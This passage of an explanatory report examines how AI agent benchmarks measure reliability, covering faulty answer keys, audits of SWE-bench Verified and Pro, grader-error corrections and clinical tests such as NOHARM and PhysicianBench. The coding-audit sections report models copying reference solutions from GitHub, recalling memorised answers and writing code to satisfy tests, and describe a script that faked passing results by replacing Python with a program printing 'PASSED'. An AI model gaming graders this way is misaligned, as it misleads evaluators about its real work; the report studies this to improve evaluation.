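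Consistency has improved little. Agents tend to choose similar actions from one run to the next but take them in a different order, and their costs vary widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Part of this is probably because weak models fail many tasks every time, which the metric counts as consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds in 17% of runs but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

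Most agents handle faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions can still make them perform worse. The effect was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few sensible ways to respond to a request, however the customer phrases it. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a research question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the later steps build on the mistake.

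The study's main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced. However, the comparison depends partly on the scales. Overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 for the weakest agent to 0.87 for the best, so even an agent that fails five tasks in six scores more than two thirds. A score that starts that high was likely to rise more slowly than a success rate that started near zero.

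### When the answer key is wrong

The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found these errors while investigating why agents fail. In one airline task, policy allows a compensation certificate for a delayed flight only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants to do neither, but the answer key still requires a $150 certificate, so an agent that follows the policy fails. The shop tasks have similar problems. One answer key requires exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's rules forbid, and some customers ask to pay "with the credit card" when they have several on file.

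Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned tasks lists further faults, including wrong passenger details, cancellations that policy forbids, and requests for dates that have already passed. Cuadron's team published a corrected version, and *SEATauBench* now uses the corrected airline and shop tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues found substantially higher success rates for every agent on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. Predictability and safety scores also improved for almost all agents, and calibration improved most. An agent that correctly and confidently refuses the certificate looks overconfident if the answer key lists refusal as wrong. Consistency and robustness showed no reliable change. That makes sense, because an agent that does the right thing five times is still consistent if it is marked wrong each time.

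The 24 removed tasks may have included hard ones as well as faulty ones, which could explain some of the rise in success rates. Even so, a benchmark that hundreds of researchers relied on had errors in nearly half of one section for over a year. An organisation that writes its own tests should expect some wrong answer keys, and can start by checking the tasks that every agent fails.

Cuadron and colleagues also measured how far agents departed from a successful sequence of steps. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing action that changed the database cut the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of that gap arises because the benchmark grades the final state of the database, which lookups can't change. Only 14% to 18% of steps change anything, so a safeguard can target them. The team built one that asks the user to confirm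 those steps, reminds the model of the relevant rules and trims its earlier history. It raised one model's success rate on the airline tasks by a relative 28%, but a language model played the user who confirmed each step, and real customers might approve requests less carefully.

### Objections to the measures

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and neither involves medicine or changes to production code. They ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, so the scores may reflect that scaffold as much as the models. They plan to test widely used coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

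In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, an independent study, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) begin to fill this gap for code. They tested two coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. They measured how often pairs of runs agree, which avoids the upward bias of the Princeton formula. When they reworded the instructions, consistency stayed fairly high, at 0.75 to 0.90. They then moved the bug report from the instructions to a simulated issue tracker, where the agent had to look it up. The success rate of one agent, Kimi-K2 in the OpenHands scaffold, fell to about 25%, though with a wide margin of error, and its consistency fell to 0.61. It still chose similar tools but used them in a different order, the same pattern the Princeton group found.

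In another of their tests, on a benchmark of software function calls, the same agent had to write its requests in XML, a data format, instead of the more common JSON. It produced so many malformed requests that its success rate fell to 0.1%. Results like these cast doubt on the high scores for robustness to new formats in the Princeton study, which changed field names and date styles but didn't move information or require a different output format. The Princeton researchers say their changes cover only some of those that occur in practice. A company about to switch issue trackers or a clinic about to upgrade its record system should rerun its tests on the new system, whatever the agent's robustness score.

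The safety scores rely on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to identify violations, and it can miss some or report ones that didn't happen. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the scores themselves less reliable, and they want to check GPT-4o's judgements against people's. Until they do, the scores are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often one will do harm. The researchers also turned off random word choice where possible, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

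In their appendix, the researchers argue that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it reaches 100%. They are answering a more basic objection, that reliability comes with capability and developers could simply keep making models more accurate. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent and can safely be certain of everything, but agents are far from that on realistic work. Below 100%, two agents with the same success rate can behave very differently, as the steady and erratic agents do.

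The tracker's results partly support both sides. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable overall, so accuracy is a fairly good guide to which models are worth considering. Some of that overlap comes from how reliability is calculated, since the Brier score tends to rise with accuracy. But the six rank differently on the two measures. The most accurate agent, which succeeds in 80% of runs, is third for reliability, behind one that succeeds in 75%. That supports the researchers' case for measuring both when choosing between good agents, which is the choice most deployers face.

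In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues add that the slow progress may speed up. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The tracker has no models newer than May 2026, so it can't show whether later ones have done better.

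Another objection is that some of these qualities aren't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but useless. The researchers respond that users can reweight the dimensions or drop those that don't apply. In the two running examples, whether the order of actions varies matters much less than whether the result does, so their owners could reasonably leave out the measure of action order.

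Engineers might also object to the word "reliability", which in their field means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The researchers say they can't yet apply that definition to agents in general, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure or what mix of tasks an agent will face. Both are easier to specify for a particular deployment. The software company knows which libraries it uses and how often they change, and it can define a failure as an update that engineers have to reverse or repair. It can then estimate the chance of a month without failures, provided its test tasks resemble the updates that actually arrive.

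## How well coding test suites grade agents' work

If the company's tests pass broken updates or reject good ones, its measured failure rate will be wrong no matter how many runs it does. Nearly all coding benchmarks use unit tests to grade agents' work, and several audits in 2026 checked how often those tests grade it incorrectly.

### Turning an old bug fix into a task

Developers keep a history of every change to their code, which benchmark makers can turn into tasks with little effort. SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from bug reports that developers had resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives the code as it was just before the fix, with the text of the bug report as its instruction. The agent does not see the human fix, known as the reference solution.

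OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark grades each run with two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass before and after the fix and check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent sees neither set, and a run succeeds only if every test passes.

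Developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix, so some tests reject other correct fixes. In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are labels that programmers add to their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name doesn't appear in the bug report the agent is given. An agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name therefore fails.

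Instructions can also be incomplete. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three bugs in one mathematical function. The instruction describes only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three.

Weak tests can pass code that doesn't work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a task that asks for a cache, a store of recently used data. The tests cover only its error handling, so they pass a cache that never saves or returns anything.

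Finally, an agent's model may have been trained on the answers, since the bug reports and their fixes are public. Strict tests and incomplete instructions make scores too low, while weak tests and memorized answers make them too high.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks from SWE-bench in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed review became SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it in almost every model launch. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark.

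OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI reported on 23 February 2026 that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults. Tests were too strict in 35.5% of the 138, checked for things the instructions never asked for in 18.8%, and had other faults in 5.1%.

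The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, an otherwise perfect agent would score about 84%, and the best agents were already close to that score.

Some models seemed to know details that the tasks didn't give them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task's tests require an `edit_only` parameter, which the instruction doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

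To look for more such cases, the company gave GPT-5 the answer to each task and up to 15 attempts to get three other models to reproduce it. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. These examples show that the models had seen some of the answers, but they don't show how many points this added to their scores.

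OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted five months. The benchmark has longer tasks from 11 projects, and people rewrote its instructions to state the requirements in more detail. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

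An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and earlier runs, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

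The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents found them in 4.1%. Nobody examined the 445 unflagged tasks as closely, so the audit may have missed some faults.

Other audits of the same 731 tasks reached different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work for Scale AI, the benchmark's maintainer, repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89 (66% of the total combined). Nearly half of those changes only corrected the grading software, for example by stopping it from running irrelevant tests. The fault closest to making a task unsolvable, a test for something the instruction never states, affected 141 tasks (19%). As with τ-bench's faulty answer keys, an owner needs to know the type of fault as well as the count to judge how far to trust a score.

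The best agent solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the repaired version. Newer models and the loss of 89 tasks explain part of the rise, but the repairs clearly mattered. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions had been rewritten. Every agent they tried had failed 18 of these tasks with the original instructions, and the leading agents now all solve 15 of those 18.

The team also found agents getting credit for work they hadn't done. In an early check, a leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, it still solved only 237 of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

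Another loophole came from grading each run on the virtual machine that the agent had just used. To demonstrate it, the team wrote a script that got full marks without changing the code, by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". The repaired benchmark cuts off the internet during each run, removes the later history and grades the agent's changes on a fresh copy of the code.

### What maintainers would accept

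Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, look for more than even a sound set of tests covers. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

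The reviewers also assessed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its work accepted would get 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. Roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged. The only problem with some was poor style, but others failed to fix the bug or broke something else.

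METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written fixes.

The single attempt is less of a limitation for the dependency-update agent, because it merges its work without reviewer feedback. But its owners would care much more about broken functions than style, so the 24-point gap probably overstates their problem.

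METR's study and the OpenAI audits also seem to conflict on how often strict tests reject valid fixes. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed work that the tests had rejected on 27 tasks and found a valid fix on only one. The sample is small, and METR's older models failed many tasks because their code was wrong. As agents improve, faulty tasks account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

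Newer agents still fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and the criteria for grading them. Work that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and all other work gets a weighted score. On the harder second version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, chose difficult tasks, so these scores don't predict how much everyday work a maintainer would merge.

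A high benchmark score may not carry over to a company's own code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of runs on tasks from private company codebases. The same model and scaffold solved 99.1% of the repaired SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs used only ten tasks, so a larger test could give a very different figure, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 60-point gap.

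A US export-control directive made the model Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, which allowed a test of whether benchmark scores predict useful work. The best substitute, Opus 4.8, scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares the merge rates of Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those of developers who had never used it. It found that the higher-scoring model did not get more work done overall. Merge rates are a rough measure because developers can make up for a weaker model by giving it easier jobs or repairing its work before merging it.

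### Correcting a score for grader errors

A simple formula shows how much grader errors distort a score. Let r be the share of runs that are truly correct, t the share of correct work that the tests pass, and f the share of wrong work that they pass. Then

Observed rate = t × r + f × (1 − r)

and solving for r gives

True rate = (observed rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs on a test suite that passes 95% of correct runs (t) and 30% of wrong ones (f). The share of runs that are actually correct is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 46%. Out of 100 runs, about 46 are correct, of which 44 pass, and 54 are wrong, of which 16 pass.

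The answer is sensitive to both error rates. All the rows below start from an observed rate of 60%.

| Correct work passed (t) | Wrong work passed (f) | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 53% |
| 95% | 30% | 46% |
| 95% | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | 10% | 71% |
| 80% | 30% | 60% |

In the last row, out of every 100 runs, the tests reject 12 correct ones and pass 12 wrong ones, so the errors cancel and the score is right. An owner who saw only the score would think the grader was accurate.

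There is evidence that f is close to 30% on real benchmarks. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that looks for mistakes in runs that have already passed. An AI agent lists what the instruction requires and writes new tests for anything the run may have missed. A new test counts against the run only if the reference solution passes it, the run fails it, and a second AI agent agrees that the instruction requires the behaviour. Of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed such a test.

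The 34.4% figure is the share of passing work that is wrong, which differs from f, the share of wrong work that passes. We can roughly estimate f from the study's counts if we assume that every run the original tests rejected was wrong.

| Benchmark | Runs | Passed | Passes found wrong | Share of passes that are wrong | Estimated f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
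| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |

Work that passed its tests was much more likely to be correct on SWE-bench Verified than on the other two benchmarks, mostly because fewer runs there were wrong in the first place. The three sets of tests let through about the same share of wrong work (f). DeepSWE's tests were written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, but by this estimate they did no better. Some rejected runs were probably correct, which would make the true f higher. However, language models wrote and judged the new tests behind these estimates and may have counted some sound work as wrong, which would make it lower.

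Grader errors also shrink the differences between agents. With t = 95% and f = 30%, a true improvement of 10 points appears as 6.5. If all agents had the same t and f, their order would stay the same, but f depends on the agent. An agent that copies answers or writes code to satisfy the tests will have more of its wrong work pass. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes UTBoost, an earlier project that added tests to two versions of SWE-bench and found 345 wrong solutions marked as passing. Correcting these grades changed 18 leaderboard positions on one version and 11 on the other. A team should therefore measure t and f again when it changes its agent.

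### Checking a team's own tasks

A team that builds tasks from its own repositories can find many of these faults before it runs an agent. The easiest check is to run the new tests on the old code, where they should fail. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes meant to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. The owners of the dependency-update agent could install a library version known to break their code, leave the code unchanged, and see if the tests fail. They should also run the tests several times on the engineers' own solution, since any failure there points to a fault in the tests or the machine.

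Lu and colleagues had each task's author write two further solutions. The grader should reject the first, which is deliberately wrong or incomplete, and pass the second, which is valid but different from the reference solution. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of another set of coding tasks, likewise counts a test as too strict only after the test has rejected an actual alternative fix, which settles arguments between reviewers quickly.

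The best way to check whether instructions are clear is to give them to a second engineer who hasn't seen the original task or its solution. Dan and colleagues released a rewritten instruction only if such an engineer could pass the hidden tests working from the text alone. This takes expert time, so a small team might reserve it for tasks that every agent fails. The team should also examine some tasks that every agent passes, because weak tests can accept wrong solutions.

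Private code is less likely than public code to be in a model's training data, but an agent can still find the answer during a run. The team should remove all later history from the copy of the code, cut off the internet and grade the changes on a clean machine. A dependency-update agent has to download libraries, so its owners would need to give it a local store of the versions available at the time.

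Engineers can then grade a sample of runs by hand, taking some that passed and some that failed. This gives a corrected score without separate estimates of t and f:

True rate = observed rate × share of passes that are right + (1 − observed rate) × share of failures that are right

Suppose the agent passes 60% of runs, and engineers read 30 passes and 30 failures. They find that 22 of the passes and two of the failures are correct. The corrected rate is 0.60 × 22/30 + 0.40 × 2/30, or about 47%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score and every company's internal benchmark should come with a record of such checks, including what reviewers removed and how much uncertainty remains. Without that record, a team that changes models every few months would have to rediscover which of its tasks are faulty.

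The dependency-update agent's owners have another reason to look for weak tests, because the tests that grade the agent also determine which updates go into production. If the agent makes 5,000 updates a year and gets 5% wrong, and the tests pass 30% of the wrong ones, 75 broken updates go live each year. Engineers would struggle to spot them by inspection. Barnett found that agent-written changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same when merged as those that didn't. Tests that passed only 15% of wrong updates would cut the 75 to about 38, with no change to the agent.

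## How well clinical tests predict safety in care

Evaluators can't test a clinical note by running it, as they can with code, and the harm from a bad note may appear weeks later. Most clinical tests therefore grade something easier to observe, such as an exam answer or a written plan, in the hope that it predicts what would happen to patients. Tests closer to real care usually predict this better, but they cost more and take longer.

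| Type of test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Whether a model knows the facts | Deciding what to ask, look up or do |
| Written cases | What the advice contains and omits | Tools, and what people do with the advice |
| A simulated record system | Whether an agent finds data and carries out actions | Clinicians' checks |
| People using a model | How much of the model's ability reaches the user | Real patients |
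| Real visits, with the output kept out of care | Performance on real patients | Effects on those patients |
| Randomised trials in clinics | Effects on patients | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

### Exam questions

The writer of an exam question has already done much of a clinician's work by collecting the relevant facts and listing the possible answers. A model that picks the right antibiotic from five options might not ask about allergies if the question didn't mention them. Exam questions also can't be used to measure omissions, because the model only has to choose one answer.

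Exam scores no longer distinguish well between models either, because models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, as *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) notes. The paper also cites studies in which models scored well on exam questions about medical images without having the images. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models had to gather the facts themselves by questioning a simulated patient, and their diagnostic accuracy could fall to a tenth of its level on static questions.

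### Written cases and errors of omission

A more realistic test describes a patient and asks the model what to do. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, takes its cases from messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care asked specialists for advice. The team chose 100 cases from ten specialties and changed details to protect patients' privacy. Specialists then approved ten variants of each case, with added details that shouldn't change the advice. Including these variants, the current version has 1,100 tasks.

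To build the grader, the team asked eight language models to suggest both sensible and harmful things a doctor might do in each case, then condensed the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take that option, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor shouldn't, so recommending it is an error of commission. The further a rating is from the middle, the greater the potential harm from the error. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

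In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro made an error of commission by advising that she receive the dose with extra drugs to prevent a reaction.

Wu and colleagues studied 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. All of these systems give advice, but none acts on a patient's record. Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical search tools had the lowest error rates.

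For comparison, the team calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Relative to that baseline, the worst model reduced the potential for severe harm by only about a third and the best system by more than 90%.

A clinic can't use these percentages as its own error rate. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the grader, a language model, is strict. It often counts an omission when an answer implies an action without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a clinician might have arranged without a reminder. The grader agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, so its strictness is a bigger concern than random mistakes.

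The team kept 70% of the cases private to guard against memorisation, which inflates coding scores. To check that this worked, they trained a model on the public cases. It scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones, and none of the systems they evaluated showed that pattern.

If four in five serious errors in the clinical drafting agent's notes are also omissions, and clinicians catch each type of error at the same rate as in the earlier example, they will miss 420 of every 1,000 serious errors. They missed 300 in that example, where half the errors were omissions.

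Omissions can also depend on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 4 for the harm caused by what they leave out. On one of its harm-reduction scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 scored 0 or 1 on many other scenarios. A model with a good average could therefore still regularly leave out something important on a particular subject.

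### How the answer format affects a triage score

The best-known clinical test of 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a few cases and on how the model has to answer. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version of its chatbot for health questions, how urgently patients needed care. They ran the test in January 2026, the month ChatGPT Health launched.

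The researchers wrote 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient, from 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with findings such as vital signs and lab results and one without. They ran every vignette through ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), even if it would normally have asked a question first.

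The headline result was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. That was 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes about two conditions, according to the paper's supplement. Of the 33, 28 involved asthma attacks and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In additional tests on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department all 128 times. Including those responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%.

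ChatGPT Health also sent 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to a doctor. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool's suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described how they would harm themselves. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, the alert appeared in all 16 runs that left out lab results and vital signs, and in none of the 16 that included them.

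According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the required format had shaped the result by giving the same 60 vignettes to six newer models (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). They used both the original wording and a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

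| | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

An earlier version of the paper argued that letting models answer in free text would largely fix the problem. One experiment still supports this. Given the team's own asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs but in no more than six of 25 when they had to choose a letter. The results on the original vignettes contradicted the argument, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim.

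In the free-text answers that counted as under-triage, the models usually told the patient to get care the same day, and often to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a home glucose reading was high. The four-letter scale has no option for such advice, so the graders recorded it as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who checked two of these answers considered both safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient without test results needed to go to the emergency department, so the answer key may be wrong for that vignette.

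The format can't explain everything, though. With the original wording and a required letter, the six newer models sent the asthma patient with test results to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in only three of 16 conditions. The newer models were tested in just one of those conditions, but ChatGPT Health got that one wrong. This may be because it was running on GPT-5 mini, according to the original study's log, which is smaller and older than most of the six. Fraile Navarro's team didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show whether OpenAI's later updates have fixed the failure.

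A clinic testing its own system should make the model answer in the format it will use in practice, and let it ask questions if patients will be able to answer them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies so that every model gets the same information.

### Agents in a simulated record system

The clinical drafting agent has to search a record, decide what to do and create orders, and PhysicianBench tests whether agents can do all three. Liu and colleagues turned real requests for specialist advice into 100 tasks across 21 specialties, and 11 physicians reviewed them. Each run starts with a fresh copy of a medical-record system containing one patient's record, adapted from real Stanford data. The agent can search test results and notes, order drugs, tests and referrals, and write documents. The average task takes 27 tool calls.

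The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total. Some graders query the record system to check, for example, whether the agent ordered the right drug at the right dose. Others use a language model to judge the agent's reasoning and notes against a rubric. A run succeeds only if it passes every checkpoint.

The team tested 12 models with the same simple scaffold. These were the best results, together with the best open-source model:

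| Model | Average success rate | Succeeded in all three runs (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-source) | 18.7% | 6% |

The paper gives GPT-5.5 a pass@3 of 57.4%, which is probably too low. With three runs per task, pass@3 is the share of the 100 tasks that the model solved at least once, so it should be a whole percentage. The published scores are consistent with GPT-5.5 solving 28 tasks three times, 21 twice and 13 once, which would make pass@3 62%. Its results would then have varied between runs on 34 tasks, and it would have failed 38 every time.

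The all-or-nothing scoring makes agents look worse than scoring each checkpoint separately would. Tasks have about seven checkpoints, so an agent that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of tasks if its failures were independent. A missed checkpoint isn't necessarily harmful, and no clinician reviewed the agents' work before grading. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

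Knowing how the models failed is more useful to a deployer than knowing their scores. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached a wrong conclusion. More often they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, much like the omissions in NOHARM. Opus also sometimes contradicted the chart, for example by saying a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug that the record listed.

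In another common failure, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. This can't happen in a system that only gives advice. A clinician who reads "start a statin" in a draft may assume that the prescription is waiting for a signature. The owners of the clinical drafting agent could catch many of these failures with software that flags any action in a note that has no matching order in the record.

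### People using a model

NOHARM and PhysicianBench test systems working alone, but most clinical AI works with a person. Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study on the NOHARM cases with 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with a GPT-5.4 chat window, and two with any tools they liked. The same rubrics and language-model grader scored the 606 plans.

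Physicians did better when they could use AI, whether they were given a chat window or chose their own tools. But many of the AI systems scored higher alone than physicians did with AI. Physicians who used the chat window exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' actual plans or the model's, because the physicians and the model tended to make different mistakes.

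Some of the gap may come from the grading, since the rubrics reward complete written plans and an experienced doctor may leave out obvious steps. Even so, a hospital can't assume that clinicians using a model will do at least as well as the model alone.

Models may lose even more of their accuracy when patients use them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave adults descriptions of common medical problems and asked what care they would seek. They randomly assigned participants to use a language model or their usual resources. According to Ranji's summary in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, the model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but its accuracy "dropped dramatically" when people supplied the information. Some users left out important details or misread the answer. The model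 sometimes focused too much on a single term, or gave different answers to people who described similar symptoms.

The two studies suggest different improvements. The physicians had good suggestions on the screen and didn't use them, so a checklist for accepting or rejecting each one might help. For the public, part of the problem was that the model never received the facts it needed, so it would have to ask better questions.

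### Real patients, with the output kept out of their care

A silent trial tests a system on real patients without exposing them to its mistakes. The system runs during normal work, but nobody uses its output. The medical group could let its agent draft notes for a few weeks, hide the drafts from clinicians, and compare them with the notes the clinicians wrote. That would test the agent on real accents, interruptions and incomplete records, though it wouldn't show how carefully clinicians would read the drafts.

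A study in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, used a related design and found that expert reviewers can be misled when they read only the notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers with three years' training see 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined each patient separately and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the physician rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

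The model's advice led health workers to revise their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%, and they overwhelmingly found the advice helpful. Three academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement in them. The advice removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia that came back negative, and it didn't significantly increase the number of cases found.

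Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewers who see only the written record can't account for what the health worker missed or didn't write down. A revised plan may therefore match the note better without being any better for the patient. Rubrics that clinicians write from a transcript, as they did for Hyperscribe, have the same problem, because a transcript omits what the clinician saw or felt during the examination. So the medical group should have the clinician who saw the patient grade some of the drafts.

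The study also gives rare evidence on how well people filter a model's advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. Fully trained doctors would probably choose better, but a deployer should measure this before relying on it.

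### Trials in working clinics

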